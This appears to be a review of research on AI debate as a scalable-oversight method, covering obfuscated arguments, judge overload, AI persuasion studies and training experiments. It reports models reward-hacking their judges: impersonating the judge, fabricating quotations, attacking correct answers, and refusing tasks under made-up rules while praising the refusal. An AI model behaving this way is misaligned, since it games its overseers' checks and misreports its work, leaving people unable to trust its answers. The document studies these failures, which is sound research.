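Barnes observed that the 2025 version excluded any argument in which errors can accumulate, including proofs that need every step to be correct. Under the more gradual 2026 definition, an argument that needs all *q* of its subclaims has ρ equal to *q*, so the protocol still applies but has no advantage over an opponent that picks branches at random.

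Many important arguments have this form. A mathematical proof fails if one necessary step fails. A contract is safe only if no clause contains a serious error, and companies and governments have lost millions over misplaced commas. A case that rests on a bare majority of papers, 50 out of 99, fails if one of the 50 is wrong. Arguments from many studies, witnesses or tests are usually more stable. For software, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the prover should supply enough tests for the case to survive doubts about any one of them. For mathematical subclaims, they suggest proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, which would leave the fuzzier subclaims to prover-estimator debate.

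In their 2025 post, Brown-Cohen and Irving showed how to build a stable argument from enough independent pieces of evidence by taking majority votes. But a judge may not be able to tell whether the evidence is independent. For example, favourable reports from three inspectors are much weaker evidence if all three relied on the same faulty gauge.

### Putting a price on sensitivity

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents simpler rules for the same class of problems. The first debater splits its claim into subclaims and says which are true. The second debater calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in these answers. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, the first debater loses immediately. Otherwise the second debater draws one subclaim at random, with those that matter more being more likely to be drawn, and the debate continues with it.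 At the end a person judges a single small claim, and the first debater wins only if its answer to that claim is correct.

The measure of sensitivity, fractional block sensitivity, comes from an older branch of complexity theory and equals ρ. Suppose a debater says that most of the literature supports a statistical method because 66 of 99 papers do. If the majority is actually against it, at least 17 of those 66 papers must be wrong or misreported, so checking one at random finds a bad one about a quarter of the time, which corresponds to a sensitivity of about 4. If the debater claims only 50 of the 99 papers, one bad paper may be enough to overturn the result, and the sensitivity is 50.

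With a limit of ρ and *d* splits, one debate catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*. For ρ = 4 and three splits, this is one in 64, so about 190 debates would give a 95% chance of catching it. If every claim splits into 99 subclaims, checking everything would mean judging 970,299 small claims. The method amounts to random checking. That would usually miss a single flaw among a thousand steps, but here the rules forbid arguments that a rare flaw could overturn.

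The new rules improve on prover-estimator debate in two ways. The guarantee holds for each question, not just on average. Following the rules honestly is also a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the opponent does, whereas in prover-estimator debate the estimator's best strategy depended on the prover's. Li and colleagues argue that dominant strategies are much easier to reach in training.

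They also prove that if every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and all the final questions are different, any checker that can learn about human judgement only by asking needs at least on the order of ρ^*d* questions. For ρ = 4 and three splits, a checker that is right 90% of the time needs at least 52 questions. When all the subclaims in an argument are necessary, ρ^*d* is the size of the whole argument, so the judge must check nearly everything under any rules of this kind.

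Li and colleagues see two possible ways past this limit. One is to exploit some structure in human judgement beyond the answers people give to questions, although they doubt that anyone could "read the code" behind it. The other is to use more of the second debater's ability. The original hope for debate was that a knowledgeable opponent would lead the judge to the mistake, but their protocol uses only the second debater's understanding of how the argument fits together, not any knowledge of whether its subclaims are true.

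Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, propose a method that has no opponent. They say it may be unrealistic to assume that two AI models have equal abilities and that one of them is truthful. According to Li and colleagues, the method works for some computations whose result survives errors in a small fraction of the human judgements, and for others in which those judgements have a special algebraic structure. Robust arguments may therefore not always need a debate. However, the method requires a fixed description of the whole computation at the start, while Li and colleagues let the first debater split claims as the debate goes on.

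### A first attempt at training

Debaters may be unable to learn a good strategy even when one exists. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters that are limited in knowledge but not in computation. These debaters see one verdict per debate and must use the verdicts to work out how the judge decides, whereas prover-estimator debate assumes that debaters can already predict human judgements well. In some cases, debaters that oppose each other never learn the right answers, while debaters that cooperate learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

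In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) ran what they call the first end-to-end test of the prover-estimator protocol, training language models under its rules. The prover and the estimator both started as copies of Llama 3.2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They debated proposed answers to multiple-choice questions from QuALITY, a reading test with passages of several thousand words. Stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge, checking the final subclaims several times and taking the majority verdict.

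Training ran for up to 100 rounds, each with three debates per question. Guan and Hou updated the estimator every round to bring its probabilities closer to the judge's verdicts. They updated the prover every fifth round by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for exposing the estimator's errors and for reaching correct answers. This schedule follows the theory, in which the prover stays fixed for a while as the estimator adapts to it.

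Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy hovered around 0.6 with no upward trend, compared with 0.5 for random guessing on evenly balanced claims. The prover's average reward stayed mostly negative, and a measure of how far the prover had moved from its starting point barely changed. Results were similarly erratic for versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter run took four days for 120 rounds. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, the subclaims drifted away from the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it had access to the passage.

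Guan and Hou conclude that the models settled into degenerate strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. Their measurements are better evidence that the strategies conveyed no information than that they exploited the estimator. They write that the trained prover behaved much like an unchanged model that sometimes won by chance, which is hard to reconcile with a learned exploit. They also call the failure structural and not a result of scale, yet list small models, limited computing power and shallow debates among its likely causes.

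The experiment provides very little evidence about the theorem, because it did not meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem assumes an honest prover that can answer every subclaim and split its case in a stable way, but the provers in the experiment often could not produce a relevant subclaim. The training also departed from the theoretical protocol, in which the estimator loses exactly what the prover wins. Guan and Hou instead trained the estimator directly on the judge's verdicts about subclaims. They did not build debates with hidden flaws or measure obfuscation, so even a successful run would not have shown that the rules prevent it. The study does show that small models can fail at this game before dishonesty becomes the problem, and that noisy verdicts and incoherent subclaims can leave them with almost nothing to learn from.

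### How much of the obfuscation problem remains

In theory, the new rules solve the half of the problem that concerns false answers, because a prover can't gain on average from an error hidden from both itself and its opponent. This holds for unstable arguments too, but it assumes that the final human verdicts are correct and that the estimator knows what the prover knows and has more computing power. Li and colleagues' rules require less of the second debater, but they also rely on correct final verdicts.

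The other half of the problem is accepting honest arguments that look just like obfuscated ones, and the proofs help with this only when the honest argument is stable. Barnes praised the technical work in 2025 but did not think the protocol solved her original examples. Li and colleagues supported her caution in 2026 by proving that sensitive arguments still take a lot of work to check under any rules of this type.

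No one has tested whether capable models would learn the honest strategies, or how often they could find a stable argument for something they know. Jacob Pfau, replying to Barnes, proposed a way to study the second question. The debaters would see a textbook proof hidden from the judge and argue about whether it uses a particular theorem. A dishonest debater could present a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would have to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear. Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence would look like in that case.

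## Arguments too long or too fast for the judge to check

Unlike obfuscation, overloading the judge can defeat an honest debater that knows exactly what is wrong with the argument. The judge runs out of time, attention or patience before the debater finishes correcting it.

### A judge with limited patience

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) separates the two problems using a simple mathematical model called feature debate. The world is a long list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the answer to the question depends on some of them. For a yes-or-no question, an answer of 1 means yes and 0 means no. Both debaters see every feature. Each gives an answer, and then they take turns revealing one feature at a time until each has revealed *N*. The judge updates its belief correctly after every turn but can consider only 2*N* features. The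 debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate wins.

The judge can check one feature per debate, so a debater's opponent would expose any lie about a feature. Kovařík and Carey therefore consider only true statements. Since both debaters know everything and neither lies, no error is hidden from the honest side. The debate can fail only because of what the debaters choose to reveal and how much the judge can take in.

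If the answer depends on at most *N* features, the debate reaches the correct answer, because the honest debater can reveal them all without help. With *N* + 1 relevant features, this guarantee fails, and the winning answer can be as wrong as possible. For some questions, both debaters do best by answering "one half" whatever the truth is.

### When the truth takes longer to show

Some questions are unfair because one side has much more to prove. Suppose the question is whether *K* features all equal 1, and they do. The honest debater has to reveal all *K*, while its opponent only has to withhold them and can spend its turns on irrelevant features.

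For example, two debaters disagree about whether all ten fire doors in a building work. The judge initially gives each door a 50% chance of working, so the chance that all ten work is 1 in 1,024. In fact they all do, and each working door that the honest debater reveals doubles the judge's estimate. With ten turns, the estimate reaches 100% and the honest debater wins. With nine, it reaches 50%, a tie that the rules settle at random. With eight, it reaches only 25%, and the dishonest debater wins without having shown the judge anything.

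Kovařík and Carey also describe a harsher version, in which each feature can take any value between 0 and 1 and the answer is "yes" only if all *K* are exactly 1. The judge finds this so improbable that its estimate stays at zero until it has seen every feature. An honest debater with one turn too few to show them all therefore does no better than one that says nothing.

If the true answer to the question about the doors is "no" because door 7 is broken, the honest debater reveals door 7 and wins in one turn. So in a short debate, the judge can catch a false claim that all the doors work but can also reject a true one.

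In ordinary language, the honest debater could say that all ten doors work and challenge its opponent to name one that doesn't. Feature debate doesn't allow such general claims, and Kovařík and Carey think these claims are critical to debate's success. They imagine a dispute about whether a picture shows a dog or a cat, where the judge can inspect only one pixel. One debater says that a brown patch is the dog's ear, and the other says it is a collar on a white cat. The debaters keep making more specific claims until they disagree about the colour of a single pixel. This works if the opponent of a false claim can find the detail that refutes it, which an obfuscated argument prevents.

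A case built from many weak pieces of evidence is harder to shorten. Kovařík and Carey analyse debates in which every feature is independent evidence for one side or the other, so each debater does best to reveal its strongest pieces. Suppose the honest side has 30 pieces that each multiply the odds in its favour by 1.5, and the dishonest side has five that each multiply its odds by 4. All the evidence together favours the truth by about 187 to 1. But after five turns each, the judge favours the wrong answer by about 135 to 1, and the honest side needs 18 turns to overtake.

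The judge can sometimes tell that it has stopped too early. If both debaters lead with their strongest evidence, no later piece can be stronger than the last one the judge saw. A judge that also knows how many relevant features remain can work out whether they could reverse the verdict. Short debates are also more reliable when a few features matter most. In one version of the model, each feature matters at most half as much as the one before, and after 25 turns per debater the winning answer is off by at most about 3% of the full range of possible answers.

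### Stalling

A dishonest debater can also make the honest debater's case longer. Kovařík and Carey show this by adding an unlikely problem to the question, along with an equally unlikely fix. The judge's estimate doesn't change while neither has been mentioned. When the dishonest debater reveals the problem, the estimate drops to zero, and the honest debater has to use a turn to reveal the fix. In the building example, the problem might be that the fire alarm failed last month, and the fix that an engineer has since replaced it. Both statements are true, so stalling overlaps with the selective use of evidence.

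Some problems raised in a debate take several facts to explain away. Suppose each debater has 20 turns and the honest one needs five for its main case. If the dishonest debater uses four turns to raise four problems, and each takes four replies to answer, the honest debater needs 21 turns, one more than it has. It also can't reply to a problem raised on the last turn of the debate.

The order of speaking can decide the debate. Suppose the question is whether the number of 1s among ten features is odd or even. The judge thinks each feature has a 99% chance of being 0, but all ten are 1. After seeing the first 1, the judge doesn't expect another, so it is about 92% sure that the answer is "odd". After the second, it is about 93% sure that the answer is "even". In a short debate, whoever speaks last can choose the verdict by revealing either another 1 or something irrelevant.

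Kovařík and Carey suggest checking a debate by reversing the speaking order. If the result changes a lot, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth. Nobody needs to know the right answer to run this check, but it doesn't catch every debate that misleads the judge. In the example with ten fire doors and eight turns, the wrong side wins whoever speaks first. They also mention holding a second debate about whether one side is arguing fairly, though they warn that this might be harder to judge than the original question.

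### Does sheer volume persuade people?

The judge in this model weighs each feature properly until the judge's patience runs out, but the amount of material may itself sway real people. The evidence for this comes from persuasion studies, in which an AI model or a person tries to change someone's mind in a text chat and no opponent replies.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The AI persuaders included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. In the first experiment, AI models moved opinions 4.6 points further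 than 56 elite competitive debaters, although the debaters had chosen the topics, researched them in advance and could win cash prizes.

The debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI models averaged 294 words and took under a second. To find out whether these differences explained the gap, Hackenburg and colleagues invited the debaters back and gave 43 of them about eight hours with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The coached debaters still finished 4.1 points behind. But when the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its estimated lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

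The limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims the AI made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. People seemed largely unable to spot falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with the listener's feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up.

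It isn't clear why more claims persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that each claim may add a little, that a longer list is more likely to include an argument a particular person responds to, or that people take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. They changed length and speed together, so they can't say which mattered more. Long, fast messages may also leave people less time to think of objections, which is the explanation closest to overloading. Opinions formed with little scrutiny usually fade sooner, but in a follow-up in September 2026, the AI's effect had lasted at least as well as the human persuaders', falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 while theirs fell from 7.3 to 0.4. This is only weak evidence against overloading, because so little of either effect was left.

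*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) found that asking models for more information can also produce more falsehoods. The study tested 19 models on 76,977 people in the UK. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. With the information prompt, 62% of the claims made by a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with other prompts. For GPT-4.5, accuracy was 56% compared with 70% in one experiment, and 72% compared with 82% in another.

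The falsehoods were probably a by-product of volume, not the reason the arguments were persuasive. When the researchers told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to make up information, it made more false claims but did not become significantly more persuasive.

Each listener in these experiments heard only one persuader, and nobody corrected the false claims, so the AI's lead over people doesn't show how often a dishonest AI would beat an honest one that writes just as fast. The number of claims a judge might have to check is more relevant. With the information prompt, GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which at least nine would be false at 62% accuracy. With other prompts it made fewer than ten, of which about two would be false. An equally fast opponent could write nine corrections almost instantly, but the judge would still have to read and assess them.

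The tie between the slowed AI and the coached debaters suggests that word limits, like those used in debate training, remove the advantage of writing more, but it doesn't show that the limits help the side telling the truth.

Some commentators doubt that AI will be as persuasive outside experiments as it is in them. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) argues that getting people's attention is the difficult part. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that study participants volunteer for long conversations full of information. These doubts are less reassuring for debate, because a judge, like a study participant, has agreed to pay attention.

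### Reading only a few points of a long debate

Overloading would matter much less if the judge could safely ignore most of what the debaters write. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the judge can do this when one debater writes out a whole computation and the other names a faulty step. For a computation of about a million steps, the judge reads only 23 bits. Twenty of them give the number of the disputed step, and the other three are the step's claimed result and the two inputs it depends on. The judge only checks whether the result follows from the inputs.

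Each doubling of the computation adds only one bit for the judge to check, so a billion steps require about 33 bits and a trillion about 43. Padding an argument therefore adds almost nothing to the judge's work. In feature debate, the honest side would need a million turns to argue that a million fire doors all work. Here, by contrast, the honest debater makes the claim once, the opponent picks a door, and the judge checks that door.

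The method also works for debates with many rounds. After the debaters finish, one of them writes out, step by step, how the judge should evaluate the whole exchange. The other points to a mistake, and the judge checks only that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that any problem debate can settle efficiently can also be settled by a debate in which the amount the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

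They also prove that the judge can't do much better. If the answer depends on every bit of a question a million bits long, the judge must read at least about 20 bits, and checking at random can lower that by only about three. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that an input of this size takes "around 20 queries", however complex the problem. But the limit they prove for a computation written out in full depends on its number of steps, so the judge may have to read 43 bits if answering the question takes a trillion steps.

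A step in these proofs is a single logical operation, much simpler than most things a human judge would have to assess. Deciding whether a study has a serious flaw, for example, requires reading far more than three bits. The method also requires an argument in which one faulty step is enough to decide the outcome. It helps less when the honest side's case rests on the combined weight of 30 modest pieces of evidence, unless the debaters can turn the weighing into steps that the judge accepts. A person who has read the rest of the debate may also find it hard to ignore.

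The proofs also assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. The judge can read so little because the opponent reads the whole argument and finds the faulty step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the judge could still read so little if the debaters' computing power were limited, and whether debates between real language models would follow the same pattern. If the opponent's time is limited too, a long enough argument could overload the opponent instead of the judge.

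## Exploiting the judge's biases

AI judges, like people, have biases that a debater can exploit. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* lists three known ones: preferences for longer text (verbosity bias), for text in a particular position, and for the judge's own writing. Training can lead a dishonest debater to exploit these biases even if it doesn't know about them.

### How training finds a judge's mistakes

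Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human raters of RLHF with an AI judge. The judge usually stays fixed while the model it scores changes, so the model can exploit the judge's consistent mistakes throughout training. Learning to exploit such mistakes is called reward hacking.

Suppose a judge accepts 60% of a model's answers that end with a confident claim to have checked the result, and 50% of the rest. At first, 1% of answers end with this claim. If each round of training makes each kind of answer more common in proportion to how often the judge accepts it, about half of all answers will include the claim after 25 rounds, and 99% after 50. This requires no intent to mislead and no understanding of why the claim works, and it can happen even when the model hasn't detected that its answer is wrong.

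Solving problems correctly also earns reward, but a trick that works on the judge may carry over more easily to new problems. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) repeated some of their training runs with a fifth of the data. The smaller dataset hurt performance on new problems much more when they rewarded correct answers than when they rewarded convincing the judge. They suggest that a judge has much the same weaknesses on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific to particular questions.

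The reward can also override a model's instructions. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues instructed the proposer to give convincing wrong answers. It complied at first, but during training it began to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, probably because this was an easier way to win. Without a critic, it then learned to exploit the judge anyway. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test because an instruction is easier to override than a dishonest habit acquired in training.

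### A proposer with no opponent

The study used problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about 67% of the test problems itself. The proposer started slightly below this level but soon overtook the judge. Kenton and colleagues used the true answers only to measure results, except in a comparison run that rewarded correct answers directly.

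Without a critic, the proposer's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the judge's approval kept rising. The proposer had learned to add commentary in which it posed as the judge or as an opponent who had found no errors. It also wrote in an authoritative tone, relied on unproven shortcuts and declared some problems flawed. By 30% of the way through training, the impersonation appeared in about 90% of answers, and by 60% it appeared in almost all. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, even though the judge never changed.

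Developers without the true answers would have seen only the rising approval, so they couldn't have known when to stop training.

### What the critic changed

With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training on true answers reached 77.3%, and debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and that figure. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.9%, but they acknowledge this is overconfident because they treated several answers to the same problem as independent. They consider the lasting accuracy more important than the two-point gain.

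Without a critic, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship) fell steadily. With a critic, it held up for much longer, and the proposer did not exploit the judge in the ways it did without one, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed.

The critic learned to point out steps that the proposer had skipped or failed to justify, which the judge found convincing. It also learned to quibble about the wording of problems, for example whether a number had to be real or could be complex. This won it some of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority.

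Some critics were told to confirm correct solutions, and others to make the strongest case against every solution. Early in training the critics often conceded, but by the end they rarely did, and they behaved the same under both sets of instructions. Telling a critic to be honest has little effect if it gets more reward for attacking.

These results depended on the word limits. In a post about the study, the DeepMind team reports that accuracy collapsed in preliminary runs without them. The team attributes the critic's advantage to speaking second, because the critic can tailor its attack to the solution, while the proposer must write a solution that will survive any attack. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words led to similar accuracy. At 150 words, the critic used more bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the debate, but the proposer's accuracy remained stable.

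### A weaker judge and a chance to reply

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than fifty words. The judge probably could no longer solve the problems itself and had to rely more on the debaters. Without a critic, the proposer learned to exploit this judge very quickly. With a critique, the judge's verdicts got worse more slowly, and adding a rebuttal from the proposer slowed the decline further.

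With the weakened judge, adding a rebuttal made the proposer almost as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and a single critique. In preliminary tests, a rebuttal did not help with the normal judge. The weakened judge's verdicts started out worse than the normal judge's but deteriorated at a similar rate.

The debaters did not become more honest. Facing the weakened judge, the critic often made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem. In its rebuttals, the proposer used capital letters and made accusations. But the judge now paid more attention to the mathematics. The rebuttal may have helped because the proposer could point out invented quotations, though Kenton and colleagues didn't establish the reason.

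### Recognising an error without convincing the judge

The critic's performance levelled off early in the main experiment, so Kenton and colleagues tested whether it could do better. They had a fixed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, write the solutions and trained only the critic, using the true answers. They rewarded one version of the critic for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong, and another for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, which meant defending correct solutions as well as attacking wrong ones.

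The first version learned to classify solutions fairly well, but the second improved only slowly, even though it started from the same model. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from or too resistant to change.

More mathematical training might therefore help the honest side find more errors without teaching it to convince this judge. The dishonest side may have the easier task, because it can use any objection that persuades the judge, true or not.

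### Critics that attack correct answers

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of Wells and colleagues, who also trained debaters on mathematics in 2026. The debaters were versions of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-30B, and the main judge was Meta's much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. In one format, the critic responded once to the proposer's solution. In another, the proposer could reply, but the critic had the last word.

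The critics learned to condemn solutions in harsh language whether or not the solutions contained errors. They repeatedly called solutions incomplete or said they fell short of a proof. In the longer format, the critic sometimes agreed with a solution at first and then denounced it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer respond. The judge's verdicts in that format became much less reliable after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

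Yet the proposers' accuracy on new problems rose throughout training and ended higher than with the judge alone, though lower than with the true answers. The plotted runs used only one random seed, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model could solve most of the problems before training, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, or word fragments. Kenton and colleagues' own debaters had more to learn, and their critics had tighter word limits. Critics in both studies learned to make dishonest attacks, but these attacks harmed the judge's verdicts much more in the Qwen runs.

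### Why a fooled judge need not produce a worse model

A proposer can improve while its judge gets worse, because training depends on how much more reward correct answers earn than wrong ones, which is different from how often the judge is right.

Suppose a model solves 80% of problems correctly, and a harsh critic leads the judge to accept only 30% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones. The judge's verdicts are right only 42% of the time, but training still favours correct answers because they are three times as likely to earn a reward as wrong ones.

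A second judge accepts 95% of answers, whether right or wrong, that end with a reassuring remark, and the model has learned to end every answer this way. This judge's verdicts are right 77% of the time, but it rewards correct answers no more than wrong ones, so training gives the model no reason to stay accurate and it may become less accurate. Kenton and colleagues' correlation measure would be about 0.18 for the first judge and 0 for the second.

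The type of mistake the judge makes also matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* argues that accepting a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning gets rewarded, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward. In the DeepMind study, the proposer without a critic benefited when the judge accepted wrong answers. The Qwen critics mostly caused the judge to reject correct ones.

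Kenton and colleagues told both debaters to mislead DeepMind's weakened judge. The critic made up arithmetic errors throughout training, and the judge's verdicts got worse. The proposer still reached about the same peak accuracy as in ordinary debates with that judge.

But this can't continue if the critic wins every time, because correct answers then earn no more than wrong ones. This may explain why accuracy collapsed in the runs without word limits.

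How much a fooled judge matters depends on what debate is used for. After training, the DeepMind team keeps only the proposer's first answer and discards the rest of the debate. Its post compares the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. The critic may even lie, as long as the pressure makes the proposer's answers more accurate. In a one-off check, however, people rely on the verdict, so a fooled judge is a failure in itself.

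A model can also get worse in ways that the DeepMind team's accuracy results don't measure. The team worries that a model rewarded in training for getting around its supervisors might become more willing to do so in general. The same model plays both proposer and critic, so being rewarded for lies in one role might affect its behaviour in the other.

### Does a stronger judge remove the problem?

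The judges in these experiments were small models, and a more capable one might be harder to fool. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this, without a critic, on ordinary requests, such as writing an essay, that have no single correct answer.

Liu and colleagues used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as a reference judge and trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores. Some of these smaller judges scored an answer immediately, while others reasoned through it first. The researchers then trained other models to earn high scores from the smaller judges and checked whether the reference judge also scored their outputs highly.

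Liu and colleagues trained models with judges that didn't reason, ranging from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Every model eventually earned top or near-top scores from its own judge and poor ones from the reference judge, though models trained with larger judges improved more before this happened. Giving a 14-billion-parameter judge detailed marking criteria made it agree more closely with the reference judge but didn't stop the model from exploiting it.

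Models trained with reasoning judges earned increasingly high scores from the reference judge, and their scores often rose sharply after 700 to 1,000 training steps. But when Liu and colleagues read the answers from one of these models, based on Llama 3.1 8B, they found that it had stopped doing the tasks. It refused requests by citing made-up rules against them, made its response appear to have ended, and then praised its own refusal. It did this consistently in the 100 examples they inspected.

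The reference judge was much larger than the model fooling it, and rewriting the judge's instructions to warn against this trick didn't help. The trick also worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which had played no part in training. On a creative-writing benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the model's answers to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. Models trained from two Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark, so training doesn't always produce an equally effective trick.

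Liu and colleagues' results suggest that fooling a stronger judge takes more skill, but that models can learn that skill in training. How well a judge scores a fixed set of answers also does little to predict how well it will hold up when models are trained against it. After training, the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with the reference judge almost as closely as an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (87.8 versus 89.3, where 100 is perfect agreement). Yet only the reasoning judge produced models whose answers the reference judge scored highly.

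The DeepMind team suspects that strong optimisation will exploit any fixed judge, however intelligent, unless training includes something to prevent it. Liu and colleagues' experiment fits this view but doesn't show what would happen in a debate, where a critic could have pointed out that the rules were made up. In the DeepMind study, a critic did stop a similar trick. The Qwen runs test a stronger judge in debate more directly. When Wells and colleagues replaced the Llama judge with the same model as the debaters, the critics still got it to reject more correct answers, though more slowly and less often.

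### Limiting length and changing the order

Word limits are the best-tested remedy in these experiments, but they don't stop a critic from being emphatic or making up a quotation. Some wrong answers may survive because 150 words weren't enough to refute them. Kenton and colleagues also tried having the proposer write in short numbered steps, which might have made its solution easier to check. With this format, accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than without it.

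Wells and colleagues suggest having both sides make their final statements at the same time, so that neither can respond to the other's last words. Carro and colleagues used simultaneous turns in one-off debates, after earlier work had found that judges can favour whoever speaks second. They also swapped the order in which the judge read the two arguments.

Simultaneous final statements wouldn't remove the critic's first advantage, since the critic must see a solution before criticising it. They also wouldn't fully prevent a critic from agreeing at first and attacking at the end, because the proposer would still have no chance to answer. A ban on changing sides during a debate, as in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, would address this more directly. Another option is to forbid new objections in the final turn.

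### Penalising baseless criticism

Wells and colleagues also propose penalizing the critic heavily if the proposer can show that its criticism is baseless. This targets the behavior that caused problems in their experiments, but someone has to decide which criticisms are baseless. If the same judge decides, the proposer can learn to make valid objections look baseless.

A penalty could also silence honest critics. Suppose a critic gains one point if the judge upholds its objection, loses three if the judge calls it baseless, and gets nothing for staying silent. The critic should object only if it thinks the objection has more than a 75% chance of being upheld. A critic that correctly suspects an error but is only 60% sure that it can convince the judge will say nothing, and the wrong answer will stand. A smaller penalty would deter fewer valid objections but also fewer bluffs.

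The DeepMind study did not test such a penalty. In preliminary runs, it did allow debates to end in a draw, which might have given the critic a reason to hold back. This worked no better than having no critic, and sometimes worked worse.

### Judges that check claims

Whether a judge checks answers for itself may matter as much as its size. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested five pairs of debater and judge models on programming and logic problems, and debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of them. In those three pairs, the judge had checked the answer itself in at least 91% of the debates it decided correctly.

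In the other two pairs, the judges checked less when a critic was present. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, checked the answer in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic but only 16% to 31% with one. It tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of testing it. The critics in these two pairs were also at most barely better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, so the drop in checking may not be the main reason debate didn't help.

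Checking arguments for inconsistencies may also protect people. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, judges who based their decision on inconsistencies chose the debater exploiting a bias in 2 of 8 cases, compared with 119 of 188 for other judges. Eight cases is a very small sample, though.

Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) combined small models into juries of three to judge whether answers were correct. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, just 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, because the strongest judges mostly failed on the same answers. Carro and colleagues likewise found no significant improvement from panels of AI judges, even after adding members. A debater that exploits a preference for long answers will win over every juror that shares it.

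### Leaving the critic untrained

The debaters in these studies attacked the judge partly because the critic was trained to win. A critic that never trains can still make mistakes, but it can't learn new ways to exploit the judge. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues kept the critic fixed while the proposer trained, and this worked no better than having no critic. They concluded that the critic has to train alongside the proposer.

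In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment reached a different result by selecting the best of many sampled answers instead of training a model. Adding an ordinary critic reduced judge exploitation on programming problems and formal proofs, but selecting the critic's most effective attacks barely improved accuracy further. This method can't reveal tricks that a model learns only through long training, which are the ones a fixed critic would have to withstand.

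## True statements chosen to mislead

A debater can lead a judge to the wrong answer using only true statements, by leaving things out or letting the judge infer something false. This can work even on a judge that isn't swayed by long or emphatic text, and a rule against lying doesn't prevent it.

### Accurate quotations for a wrong answer

Take an invented reading-comprehension debate about a story set on a stranded ship. The judge sees only what the debaters quote, and software confirms that each quotation really appears in the story. The question is who disabled the ship's radio. The correct answer is the captain, but the dishonest debater blames Dell, the radio operator, and offers three quotations:

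- "Dell spent the night alone with the radio."
- "There was solder on his sleeves."
- "'I did it,' he said at breakfast."

All three pass the check. In the story, however, the captain took a valve out of the radio before dinner. Dell found the radio dead at midnight and worked until morning to build a replacement part.

The honest debater gains nothing by disputing the quotations. It has to quote the rest of Dell's line, "She's transmitting again", which shows that the apparent confession is a report of a repair and explains the solder and the night alone. But the dishonest debater can reply that Dell broke the radio and then mended it to look loyal. The honest debater therefore also has to quote the earlier sentence in which the captain slips the valve into his coat, and explain that the radio can't work without that valve.

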